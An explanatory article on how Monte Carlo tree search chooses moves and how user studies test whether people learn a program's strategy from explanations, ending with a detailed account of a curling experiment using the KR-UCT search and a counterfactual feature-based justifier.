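# Measuring whether users learn an AI system's strategy from explanations of its search-based decisions

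## How search-based systems choose, and how a user study tests an explanation

A search-based system is a computer program that picks an action by exploring possible future moves and estimating how each one turns out. Such programs play chess and Go, and plan delivery routes, work schedules and security patrols. The strongest chess and Go programs play better than any human, and people who watch them often cannot tell what made a move good. Researchers have therefore written other programs that explain the moves, but it is less clear whether anyone learns from the explanations. Baier, Keane and colleagues asked, "Can they teach us how to play?" in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a research seminar held in 2024. Researchers can find out with a user study, an experiment in which people read an explanation and then face new situations. Silva, Bowling and Lelis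 (2021) ran one with 122 people, using the sport of curling, in *Teaching People by Justifying Tree Search Decisions*.

### From a game tree to a move

A game tree contains every sequence of moves that could follow from the current position. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch leading to a new position, and each new position has branches of its own. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of moves available in a typical position as about 35 for chess and 180 for Go. Two moves by each side then give about 1.5 million sequences in chess and just over a billion in Go. The number keeps multiplying with each further move, so no program can search the whole tree.

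Older programs looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions they reached with a hand-written formula, such as a count of the pieces. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, needs no such formula. It relies on playouts. A playout is a simulated continuation of the game to its end, in the simplest version with both sides moving at random. One random playout is nearly worthless as evidence about a position, but the average of several thousand can be quite informative. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, describe four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

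1. Selection: starting at the root, the program moves down through the part of the tree it has already stored, picking one branch at each level, until it reaches a position with an untried move.
2. Expansion: it adds the position that the untried move leads to.
3. Simulation: it runs a playout from that new position and notes who won.
4. Backpropagation: it carries the result back up the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of every position on the way and updating each position's average result.

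Some systems change the third step. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, replaces the playout with an estimate from a trained neural network.

Most of the cleverness sits in the selection step. If the program always followed the branch with the best average, a good move that lost its first two playouts might never get another chance. If it spread its visits evenly, it would waste most of them on bad moves. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, borrowed a solution from the problem of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. At each position the program follows the move with the highest value of

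$$Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average result so far (0 for a loss, 1 for a win), $n$ is the number of times the program has tried the move, $N$ is the number of visits to the position the move is played from (the parent), and $C$ is a constant that sets how strongly the search favors less-tried moves. The square-root term is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries a move and grows slowly as it tries others instead. Kocsis and Szepesvári write $2C_p$ in place of $C$. With $C_p = 1/\sqrt{2}$, this equals $\sqrt{2}$, the value that Świechowski and colleagues recommend trying first.

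In an example with $C = 1$, a parent has 100 visits. Move A averages 0.60 over 70 visits, and move B averages 0.55 over 30.

- Move A: $0.60 + \sqrt{\ln 100 / 70} \approx 0.60 + 0.26 = 0.86$
- Move B: $0.55 + \sqrt{\ln 100 / 30} \approx 0.55 + 0.39 = 0.94$

So the program explores B next, although A has the better record. If B's average stays at 0.55, B receives the next 20 visits before A overtakes it again. If the constant $C$ had been below about 0.37, the program would have stayed with A.

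The rule only decides which move to search next, so the program would not necessarily play B. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits or the one with the highest average, and in this example A has both. Sometimes these are different moves. Browne and colleagues report that the Go program Erica keeps searching when that happens, and that this change raised its win rate against another program, GNU Go, from 47 to 55 percent.

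The program uses the same rule to choose the opponent's moves, but scores results from the opponent's side, so it gradually tries the opponent's strongest replies more often. A move's average result therefore measures how well it does against more or less random play at first, and slowly comes to measure how well it does against good play. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of choosing the wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulated games grows, though a real program stops long before reaching that limit.

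### Why the result is hard to explain

This procedure does not record reasons for its choices. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and a search-based system has one only in the sense that anyone can run the search on a position and see which move it selects. The program contains no written version of that rule. The search leaves behind a tree of thousands of positions, each with a visit count and an average value.

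Small search trees are easy to read, but Baier and Kaisers point out in *Explainable Search* that a tree with thousands of nodes is difficult even for the algorithm's designer, and that a chess student has no hope of following one in real time. In *Towards Explainable MCTS* (2020), they note that two runs of the same algorithm on the same problem can build different trees and choose different moves. Plans also change from turn to turn. For example, a chess program that was putting pressure on a rook may turn to the centre of the board after one unexpected reply.

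The numbers in the search tree do not help a learner much. Suppose a student sees that move A scored 0.60 and move B 0.55. The student can tell that the program prefers A, but not why. The gap may come from a single strong reply several moves deep, averaged in with thousands of other continuations. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of visit counts and value estimates, which are often all that a user sees.

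Unlike a neural network that maps a position straight to a move, a search tree records futures that a move might lead to, so an explanation can refer to specific things that might happen next. The difficulty is choosing which of them to mention.

### One decision or a whole strategy

A local explanation covers a single decision, and a global explanation summarises how the system behaves in general. Baier and Kaisers compare this to the difference between explaining the next chess move and explaining how to play chess. They doubt that a summary of a whole strategy would help their imagined chess student, because it would probably be too abstract or too long.

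Global explanations can still help people judge what a system can do, choose between systems, and decide when to trust a recommendation, according to *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022). They are hard to produce because a summary has to cover so many situations. One shortcut, which the paper tests in a maze, is to compare the system with one the reader already knows, here called Alice. The explanation gives the system's action in some squares and only "same as Alice" in others.

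A local explanation is shorter, but it covers only one situation, so someone has to choose which situations to explain. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports two user studies that combine summaries of behaviour with explanations of single decisions, and the researchers first had to choose which states to explain.

For teaching, the interesting case lies between the two, when a person reads why one move was good and then chooses well in a different position. That person has worked out part of the general strategy from a single local explanation, though some readers may not manage this.

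### Reasons for a choice, and how the choice came about

In tree search, a justification, which gives reasons why a choice is good, often differs from an account of the process, which describes how the system arrived at that choice.

In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) describe how their program played Gomoku, a game of getting five in a row. After 4,671 iterations of the four steps, it chose a move with an estimated win probability of 54.91 percent, although 95 other moves had higher estimates. The highest estimate was 100 percent, presumably because that move had won all of its few playouts. The program also used a second statistic to choose, which averages over all playouts in which a player made the same move at any later point. In a variant of tic-tac-toe, the program passed over a move whose estimate was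 0.02 points better because the search had visited that move less often.

"The search visited this move most" describes the process well but is almost useless to someone learning Gomoku. A coach might instead point out that the move blocks a row of three. That could be an excellent justification even though nothing in the program's search represents a row of three.

Which of the two a person needs depends on their goal. Kowalski and colleagues distinguish users who want to understand the program from users who watch it to understand the game. Someone who wants to play well can ignore the program's blind spots, but someone who has to predict its next move (researchers call this forward simulation) needs to know about them, and a justification that makes every move sound wise may hide them.

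Existing explanation systems fall at various points between these two aims. Baier and Kaisers built a system that uses the search statistics but deliberately does not replay the search step by step. It might tell the user that one move was searched thoroughly and another only briefly, so the estimate for the second is less certain. Silva and colleagues construct their justifications separately, after the search has finished. Lu and colleagues have a language model answer questions from the recorded search tree. They checked whether its answers to 21 questions mentioned the key evidence, and 15 passed every check. The sample answer they print shows how such answers can go wrong. It dismisses one move for a "high" risk of 34.1 percent, although the chosen move's risk is 58.4 percent, and a few lines later gives the dismissed move's risk as 78.4 percent.

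These checks covered only the text. Readers might learn nothing even from a flawless account of the search, and Lu and colleagues leave a study with human readers to future work.

### The parts of a user study

Baier and colleagues describe a seminar where planning specialists proposed a demanding standard for understanding. To meet it, people must be able to apply what they read to new situations and notice when the approach would fail.

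Suppose researchers want to know whether written justifications of a Go program's moves teach beginners anything. They need a control group, participants who go through the same study without the explanation under test. Here the control group would see the same moves and take the same test, but without the justifications. If there were no control group, a good test result would prove little, because the beginners might have known the answers already or worked them out from the moves alone.

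Participants must be assigned to groups at random. If they could choose, the more motivated ones might all ask for the justifications and then score better because of their motivation. Random assignment does not make the groups identical, but any differences between them at the start are due to chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large those differences are likely to be.

In a between-subjects design, each person belongs to only one group, while in a within-subjects design, everyone tries every version. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used a within-subjects design to compare two ways of summarising how a team of agents behaves, with each participant completing one trial per method. This design needs fewer people because each person's results with one version can be compared with their own results with another. It suits studies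 of learning rather badly, though, because nobody can unlearn the first explanation before reading the second. Shuffling the order spreads this problem evenly across the versions but doesn't remove it.

A pre-test measures what people know before the explanation, and a post-test measures what they know after it, so researchers can compute how much each person gained. However, the pre-test's questions can alert people to what they should look for. A study with random assignment can omit the pre-test, as Silva and colleagues did for curling strategy, but it then measures only the difference between groups and not any individual's progress.

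Scores should also be compared with the chance score, which is what a person would get on average by guessing. On 20 questions with four options each, the chance score is 5, so a score of 9 suggests that the person knows something. With two options per question, the chance score is 10, so a 9 is about what guessing would produce.

Finally, a common way to measure the size of the difference is to divide the gap between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which is how far scores within each group typically spread around the average. Suppose the beginners who read the justifications average 13 out of 20, the control group averages 11, and the standard deviation in each group is about 4 points. The effect size is then 2/4 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of those who read the justifications would beat the control group's average.

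A p-value measures how often a difference at least this large would occur by luck if the justifications did nothing. In the example, the 2-point difference gives a p-value of about 0.03 with 40 people in each group, which most researchers would accept as evidence of an effect. With 10 people in each group, the same difference gives about 0.28, which few would accept. Effect sizes can also be misread, because several scales are in use. Some are based on the ranking of participants and can never exceed 1, so a value of 0.4 in one paper may describe a much larger difference than 0.4 in another.

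## What counts as having learned a strategy

Suppose a chess program moves a knight to a square where it attacks the enemy king and a rook at once. A beginner reads the explanation that the king has to get out of check, and then the knight takes the rook. The beginner might now be able to do four things.

- Predict the program's choice, by naming the move it will make in a given position.
- Choose well, by finding a good move without caring what the program would play.
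- State the rule, by saying that a move which attacks two valuable pieces at once often wins one of them.
- Transfer what they learned, by doing any of this in positions they did not study.

Transfer can be observed only through one of the other abilities. It should still be listed separately because a reader can name the right move in the studied position from memory alone.

Researchers measure prediction in several ways. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists four things people can try to identify about an agent (a program that acts step by step in an environment): its next action or actions, its overall goal, its next sub-goal, and the changes to the situation that would make it act differently. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people watched part of an agent's run, predicted its next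 action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the paper's proposed explanations as with no explanation or either of two alternative kinds.

Choosing well is about a person's own results, which can change separately from how closely their choices agree with a strategy. *Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) describes an automatic tutor that teaches people how to select projects. The researchers measured both how well people performed and how closely their clicks agreed with a near-optimal strategy computed beforehand. People who had the tutor scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on agreement than people who had no tutor, but only 0.35 higher on performance.

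A stated rule may cover only a small part of a game. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, write chess strategies as logical rules that link features of a position to a move. Their rule for a fork, the knight's trick above, requires that the moved piece attack two opposing pieces on different squares. They also measure a rule's coverage, the share of positions in which it applies. If the fork rule applied in 12 positions out of 100, its coverage would be 0.12, and a person who knew it perfectly would still need another way to choose a move in the other 88.

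Transfer can be tested on problems that are more or less similar to the ones taught. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. The final test had five questions about circuits, five about finding a clog in water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works in all three. Among the 144 people analysed, scores did not differ significantly in any domain between those who read explanations and those who learned without them. The study therefore gives no overall evidence that the explanations helped with circuits or that any benefit carried over to pipes and lists.

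### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, define two ways of testing prediction. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and predicts the system's output. In a game the input is a position $x$ and the output is the system's move $M(x)$. If $h(x)$ is the person's prediction and $T$ is the set of test positions, then

$$\text{prediction accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\mathbf{1}[h(x) = M(x)]$$

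where $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A test of good play uses almost the same formula, except that $h(x)$ is now the move the person would play and the best move takes the place of $M(x)$.

In counterfactual simulation, the person first sees an original position $x$ and the system's move there, $y = M(x)$. The researcher then changes the position to $x'$ and asks for a prediction of $M(x')$. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) isolates the contribution of an explanation $e$ by having a predictor $P$ answer twice:

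$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x') \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x')$$

The only new information the second time is $e$. Human predictors have also had longer to think by then, so it is safer to compare them with a separate group that never sees $e$.

In the chess example, the researcher might move the rook one square so that the knight no longer attacks it. A reader who understood the justification would expect the program to choose another move, whereas one who only memorised the knight move will predict it again. Questions outside games are similar. The questionnaire in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) shows five consecutive actions by a student and asks whether a neural network would detect a certain behaviour in them. Its counterfactual questions also show the network's label for the original actions.

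An explanation often doesn't determine what the system would do in the changed case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of an explanation that compares the lifespans of two animals, followed by the new question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some annotators thought the explanation settled how the model would answer, because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed, because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. The paper therefore asks annotators whether the explanation logically entails an answer, and it scores only the cases where it does. Its measure, simulation precision, is the share of those cases in which the person's inference matches the model's actual output.

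Hase and Bansal instead made people predict on every input, so that very narrow explanations would not look better than they are. This choice can change the score a lot. Suppose an explanation determines the answer for 5 of 50 changed positions, and readers get all 5 right and guess between two options on the rest. Simulation precision is 100 percent, but accuracy over all 50 positions is about 55 percent.

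### A player who is better than the system

Consider a strong player and a program that finds the best move in four positions out of five and blunders in the other one. Assume that each position has a single best move. If the player always expects the program to make the best move, the player's predictions are right 80 percent of the time, even though the player's own moves are perfect. Two other people would get different scores:

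| Person | Predicts the program's move | Plays the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player who always expects the best move | 80% | 100% |
| Strong player who knows where the program blunders | 100% | 100% |
| Imitator who plays whatever the program would play | 100% | 80% |

A researcher would have to measure both predictions and play to tell the three players apart, because the strong player who knows about the blunders would match the imitator on predictions and the other strong player on play.

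This is a bigger problem when the reader is weak at first. Suppose a beginner finds the best move half the time, reads some justifications, and then finds it 90 percent of the time. Asked to predict the program's move, the beginner names the move they would play themselves. If their errors never match the program's blunders, their prediction accuracy rises from 40 percent ($0.8 \times 0.5$) to 72 percent ($0.8 \times 0.9$), even though they have only become better at chess. Their predictions in positions where the program blunders would reveal this, because they would all be wrong both before and after reading the justifications. For the same reason, Hase and Bansal balanced their test items by whether the system was right, so that nobody could do well just by giving the correct answer.

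Researchers sometimes conflate the two goals. Krishnan and colleagues want strategies that measurably improve a player's game, but they borrow a definition of interpretability under which people should become able to predict a model's behaviour. They trained their chess rules on 1,297 moves from beginners' games, so someone who learned to predict those rules perfectly and then followed them would play somewhat like a beginner. They leave testing whether the rules improve anyone's chess to future work.

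### Two programs, one justification

Suppose two programs both choose the knight move, one using Monte Carlo tree search and the other examining every sequence four moves deep. The justification about the king and the rook fits both equally well. A reader learns something true about chess from it, but little about either program except that it chose a move with this merit.

Silva and colleagues' curling justifications raise the same issue. Their system builds a justification from the chosen shot and its expected outcome, so the same justification would fit any other algorithm that chose that shot and expected that outcome. This is not a problem in a study of whether people learn curling, but it would be in a study of whether they learn how the search algorithm behaves.

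A researcher can find out whether a reader has learned a program's strategy or only chess by testing the reader on positions where two programs play different moves. Someone who knows only chess will make the same prediction for both programs, so at least one prediction will be wrong in every position.

Two programs can always make the same moves without using the same reasoning. For example, one noughts and crosses program could search the whole game before each move, while another looked up its moves in a table compiled from the first program's answers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes an assumption that this example contradicts: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, a single justification for both programs would be exactly what we should want. Since it's false, readers could predict both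 programs' moves without knowing that only the first one searches. Prediction tests can therefore show that people know what a system does, but not that they know how it does it.

Whether that matters depends on why people are watching. Kowalski and colleagues argue that explanations for people who watch a program to learn the game should put more weight on the situation, by showing which of its properties were crucial to the decision, how those properties generalise, and which kind of response handles them best. Their system works with Ludii, a collection of over 1,400 games. Some lesser-known games are archaeological finds or new designs with no body of expert advice, so a program may be the best teacher available. A study should score play if it is for these learners, and predictions if it is for people who supervise a system. Studies for supervisors should also include plenty of positions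 where the system goes wrong.

### Right answers without reasons

Some people predict correctly or play well but can't say why. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that replicating a process does not necessarily mean understanding it, citing the difference between procedural knowledge (being able to do something) and declarative knowledge (knowing that something is the case). *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) similarly distinguishes two results of an explanation, "enabledness" and "comprehension", and treats both as matters of degree.

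In experiments, people sometimes choose the right move without giving a good explanation for it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, had people play a disguised version of noughts and crosses and then explain some of their moves in writing. On the hardest positions, players chose correctly in 49 of 86 cases, but none of the 86 explanations met the researchers' standard for a good one. Some of those correct moves were presumably lucky, and some players may have understood more than they wrote.

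*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) found a weaker form of the same split between applying a rule and stating it. In the study, 78 students read short logic programs that defined family relations without naming them. They answered seven questions about each program and tried to name the relation. For "grandfather", the 28 students who named the relation correctly averaged 6.68 correct answers, and the 46 who gave a wrong name averaged 5.15. Students who could name the relation applied the rule better, but most of those who could not name it still applied it fairly well.

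If the aim is to play well, it seems reasonable to say that someone who chooses good moves but can't explain them has learned the strategy, as long as the skill carries over to new positions. This is less clear if the person has to decide when to overrule a system, because someone who doesn't know the reasons has little to go on when a situation looks familiar but differs in a way that matters. A person can also repeat a justification word for word and be unable to use it.

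The choice of method can therefore decide the result. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, note that researchers study mental models, people's internal pictures of how a system works, through interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests, drawings and card sorting. Each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so results are hard to compare. An interviewer might conclude that the players of disguised noughts and crosses had learned nothing about the hardest positions, while a researcher who scored their moves might conclude that many had.

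### Michie's criterion and the explanatory effect

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches a person what it has learned, and that person then performs better than they would have by studying the training data alone. A program that cannot teach does not meet this third criterion, however well it plays. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at the weak level.

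*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the ultra-strong criterion makes explanation an empirical question. The criterion also includes a control group, people who had the same examples but no help. But it concerns only performance at the task, so a person could meet it without learning anything about the machine.

Ai and colleagues (2020) turn this into a formula. Let $D$ be the concept people are supposed to learn, such as "a winning move", $H$ a group of people, $E$ a set of examples, and $M(E)$ what the machine learned from $E$.

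- Unaided comprehension, $C(D, H, E)$, is people's average accuracy on new cases after they briefly study the examples.
- Machine-explained comprehension, $C_{ex}(D, H, M(E))$, is their average accuracy on new cases after they briefly study an explanation based on what the machine learned.

The explanatory effect is the difference:

$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

An explanation is beneficial if $E_{ex}$ is above zero and harmful if it is below zero. The 2025 version by Ai and colleagues requires two separate random groups of similar and sufficient size, one for each term. In that version, a positive $E_{ex}$ is necessary but not sufficient for ultra-strong learning, which also requires a statistical test.

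In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 43 students an invented chemistry puzzle whose hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent". One group of 22 studied examples and tried to work out the rule. Only one student succeeded and was excluded from the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7, so $C \approx 0.25$. A second group of 21 was shown the rule that the machine had learned, without first trying to work it out, and averaged 4.33, so $C_{ex} \approx 0.62$. The explanatory effect is about 0.37.

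That figure depends partly on excluding the successful student, who had a perfect score. Including that score raises $C$ to about 0.29 and lowers the effect to 0.33. The unaided score is also strangely low. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held, so guessing on those alone would give 2.5 correct answers on average. Perhaps many students declined to answer or had settled on a wrong rule. Part of the measured benefit may then come from clearing up confusion that the first task had created. Even so, 4.33 is well above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

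Negative effects are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a justification teaches a shortcut that works in easy positions and fails in hard ones. In easy positions, accuracy rises from 70 percent without the justification to 90 percent with it. In hard positions it falls from 60 to 30 percent, because readers trust the shortcut instead of looking for themselves. With equal numbers of easy and hard positions in the test,

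$$E_{ex} = \frac{0.90 + 0.30}{2} - \frac{0.70 + 0.60}{2} = 0.60 - 0.65 = -0.05$$

and the justification counts as harmful. If three quarters of the test positions are easy, $C_{ex}$ becomes 0.75 and $C$ becomes 0.675, so the same justification, read by the same people, has an effect of $+0.075$ and counts as beneficial. An explanatory effect always belongs to a particular mix of test questions, and it's worth reporting separately for each kind. When the 2020 study did this for its disguised noughts and crosses, it found a benefit in positions of middling difficulty and harm in the hardest ones.

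The effect also depends on what $D$ is. Suppose the strong player who always expects the best move is told exactly when the program blunders. If $D$ is "the program's move", their accuracy rises from 80 to 100 percent and $E_{ex}$ is $+0.20$. But $E_{ex}$ is zero if $D$ is "the best move", because the player already predicted it perfectly.

### From "they improved" to "they understand the system"

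Higher test scores among readers of an explanation don't by themselves show that those readers understand the system. That conclusion requires at least five premises, and each is open to an objection.

1. The explanation caused the improvement. People can also improve because they have already taken a similar test or spent longer on the problem. In the chemistry experiment, the students who took the test both before and after seeing the rule gained 3.48 points, while the comparison between separate groups gives a gain of only 2.57. The gap between those figures could be chance, but it could also be practice. A randomly assigned control group answers most of this objection.

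2. Readers learned something and did not merely copy the answer. Hase and Bansal point out that some explanations directly reveal the system's output, and that three earlier studies had tested people on the same items that the explanations described. Testing people on other items solves this.

3. What they learned holds outside the test. A reader who concludes from one justification that checking with a knight is always good will do splendidly on ten positions that contain a fork, and will lose a lot of knights elsewhere. The test needs positions where the obvious wrong lesson gives a wrong answer.

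4. The score reflects knowledge of the system. If the test asks for good moves, people can improve without holding any belief about the system at all. Even a test of prediction measures mostly chess if the program usually plays well. The premise becomes much more believable when readers foresee the program's mistakes.

5. Anyone who can predict a system understands it. Hase and Bansal accept something close to this, since they value predictability as a sign that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. The program that looks up its moves in a table is a counterexample, at least if understanding includes knowing how the system works. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) sees a lack of clarity in the field about what understanding is, and suggests that understanding why a system produced one output may differ in kind from understanding the system as a whole.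 It also allows that functional understanding might be enough for most users in many cases. A researcher who agrees can drop this premise and claim only that readers now predict the system better.

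## The curling experiment: one justified shot, 122 readers

Silva and colleagues tested whether people who had barely heard of curling could read about one shot and then pick better shots in positions they had never seen. The experiment therefore measured how well participants chose shots and whether their learning transferred. Participants did not have to predict the program's next shot.

In curling, two teams take turns sliding granite rocks down a sheet of ice towards a target of three rings, called the house. Each team throws eight rocks in a round. Only the team whose rock lies closest to the centre scores, and it gets one point for every rock that lies closer than the other team's best. Beginners therefore tend to aim for the centre, but the other team can knock a rock away if it has a clear path. A guard is a rock that stops short of the house and can block that path. Nobody may remove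 a guard until the teams have thrown five rocks, so a team that places one early can shelter its next rock behind it. The whole experiment is based on this tactic.

The centre line runs down the length of the sheet, and the tee line crosses it in the middle of the house.

### A search that pools similar shots

A chess program chooses from perhaps 35 moves, while a curling player chooses a speed, an angle and a direction of spin. Speed and angle can take any value, so there are infinitely many shots. In *Action Selection for Hammer Shots in Curling*, Ahmad, Holte and Bowling (2016) attribute missed shots to human error and small differences in the ice and the rocks. They mapped the results of shots in one position, with angle on one axis, speed on the other and darker shading for better results. The darkest patches were tiny and often surrounded by poor results. A shot aimed at such a patch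 will sometimes land beside it, so the value of aiming there is an average over the patch and its surroundings. This averaging blurs the map and leaves even less of it dark.

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search copes badly with this. Its selection rule counts how often the program has tried each move, and if no two shots are exactly alike, the count is 0 or 1 for nearly all of them. Yee, Lisy and Bowling, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Action Spaces with Execution Uncertainty*, therefore let similar shots share their results. Their algorithm is KR-UCT, for "kernel regression UCT". (UCT is the usual name for tree search with the selection rule of Kocsis and Szepesvári.) It estimates the value of a shot $a$ from all the shots $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ that it has tried in the same position:

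$$\hat{Q}(a) = \frac{\sum_i K(a, a_i)\, r_i}{\sum_i K(a, a_i)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the result of the playout that followed shot $a_i$, and $K(a, a_i)$ is the probability that a player who intends shot $a$ delivers $a_i$. The more likely a miss is, the more weight its result gets, with unlikely misses getting almost none.

Suppose a shot through a narrow gap won its playout, while two near misses hit a guard and lost theirs. If $K$ gives the shot itself a weight of 0.5 and the near misses 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.5. If a second shot, over open ice, won along with the more likely of its two near misses, the same weights give it an estimate of 0.8. Ordinary tree search would have given both shots an estimate of 1 after one playout each.

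The sum of the weights, $W(a) = \sum_i K(a, a_i)$, takes the place of the visit count. It measures how much the program knows about shots like $a$. The program explores the shot with the highest value of

$$\hat{Q}(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln \sum_b W(b)}{W(a)}}$$

which is the familiar selection rule with pooled numbers in it.

KR-UCT starts with candidate shots from a generator written for curling and adds new ones as it searches. It adds a shot whenever the square root of the number of visits to a position exceeds the number of shots stored there, so a position with 100 visits will have about ten. Each new shot is a random delivery of the shot the program just selected, drawn from $K$. When time runs out, the program subtracts the square-root term instead of adding it and plays the shot with the highest result. A shot that looks excellent will usually not be chosen if few similar shots support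 it. Yee and colleagues found that KR-UCT significantly outperformed existing versions of Monte Carlo tree search in a detailed curling simulator.

The simulator's error model is fitted to men's results from the 2010 and 2014 Olympics. Big misses are rare, but more common than a bell curve would predict. The modeled errors are those that remain after sweeping, in which teammates brush the ice ahead of the rock to correct its path, and sweeping is not modeled separately. The program's recommendations therefore suit players who can place a rock roughly where they want it. A real beginner might do better with a simpler shot, but the study only asked people to choose shots on a screen.

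Silva and colleagues express the value of a shot as a chance of winning rather than as points. Ahmad and colleagues give a good reason for this. A team two points behind with one rock left would still lose if it took a shot certain to score one point, so it should prefer a shot that scores three points only 20 percent of the time.

Silva and colleagues picked a common opening by hand for the study. Each team has placed a guard, and red is about to throw the third rock. After 1,000 iterations, KR-UCT chose to put the rock at the centre of the house, in line with red's own guard. The researchers then ran 1,000 playouts from that shot, and red won 63.56 percent of them.

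This looks high, because red threw first and yellow therefore has the advantage of the last rock of the round. Ahmad (2017), in *Action Selection for Hammer Shots in Curling*, a thesis that shares its title with the earlier paper, uses records of 28,000 games to estimate that the team starting with the last rock wins 55.7 percent of the time. Perhaps the fixed policy that plays out both sides' remaining shots uses the last rock poorly. A high figure hardly matters for teaching, because readers compare shots with one another, and an error that raises every figure by the same amount doesn't change those comparisons.

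### How the justifier picks its comparisons

Silva and colleagues wrote a second program, the Counterfactual Feature-Based Justifier (CFJ), to justify the shot. CFJ needs only the chosen shot, a way of sampling similar shots and a list of features. It doesn't use the search tree, unlike the system of Lu and colleagues, which works from the tree and extends the search where a branch contains too little evidence.

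The list has 17 yes-or-no features of the thrown rock, which the researchers took from curling manuals. The features include whether the rock stops in the innermost ring, whether it touches the tee line, whether it hits another rock on the way, and whether a guard covers at least two thirds of it.

1. It takes the shot that the search chose and computes where the rock would stop after a perfect throw. This is the intended outcome.
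2. It draws 10,000 shots from the error model, as if an Olympic player had attempted the same shot 10,000 times. For each one it records the outcome and estimates the chance of winning for a player who aims that shot.
3. For each feature, it divides the outcomes into those that have the feature and those that lack it, and adds together the variance of the winning chances in the two groups. It picks the feature with the lowest total.
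4. Among the outcomes that differ from the intended one on this feature, it finds the one that agrees with the intended outcome on the most features. The reader will see the shot that leads there.
5. It discards all the outcomes that differ on this feature and returns to step 3 with the features it has not yet used. It stops when the remaining outcomes agree on every feature.

Steps 3 to 5 adapt the usual method for growing a decision tree. Suppose there are only eight outcomes. Four end behind the guard, with winning chances of 62, 63, 63 and 64 percent, and four do not, with chances of 50, 51, 51 and 52 percent. The variance is 0.5 in each group, so the total is 1. Splitting the same eight outcomes by whether the rock lies above the centre line might put 50, 52, 62 and 64 in one group and 51, 51, 63 and 63 in the other, for a total variance of 73. CFJ would pick the guard, because whether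 the rock is behind it nearly determines the chance of winning, while knowing the rock's side of the centre line does not help predict that chance.

In the paper's example the intended shot gives a 63 percent chance of winning, and the reader sees pictures of three alternatives with a sentence about each:

- If the rock crosses the tee line, the chance falls by 5 points.
- If the rock does not touch the tee line, it falls by 12 points.
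- If the rock is not in line with the red guard, it falls by 5 points.

After the first comparison, CFJ has discarded every shot that crosses the tee line, so the rock in the second picture must have stopped short of it. By the third, the distance is right and the rock is only off to one side. Silva and colleagues included step 5 so that the reader can think about one fault at a time.

The 12-point loss comes second because CFJ ranks features by variance across thousands of outcomes, while the loss in each sentence compares only two shots. Those shots may differ in more than one feature, but the sentence mentions only one, to spare the reader effort, and so attributes the combined effect to that feature.

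Another problem is that the sentence shown to readers about one of the three alternatives misstates why the shot is worse. It attributes the loss of value to where the rock stops, but Silva and colleagues say that this spot is no worse than the intended one and that the shot loses value because the rock is more likely to hit another on the way. A reader who took the sentence literally would still avoid a risky shot, which may be all that matters to a player, but would also learn to avoid a good spot.

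The reader does not see the margin of error in these numbers. With 1,000 playouts per estimate, the standard error is about 1.5 points for each winning chance and about 2.2 points for the difference between two. A reported loss of 5 points could easily be 1 or 9. The 12-point loss is more clearly real, with a range of roughly 8 to 16.

The pseudocode also has a quirk in step 3, which simply adds the two variances, whereas decision-tree methods normally weight each group by its size. A feature that splits off a few nearly identical outcomes can therefore score misleadingly well, because the small group adds almost nothing to the total. A feature that divides the outcomes in half would have to explain more than half of the variance to beat it. This caused no visible problem in the curling example because the features there are sensible, but anyone who adapts CFJ to another game should probably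 add the weights.

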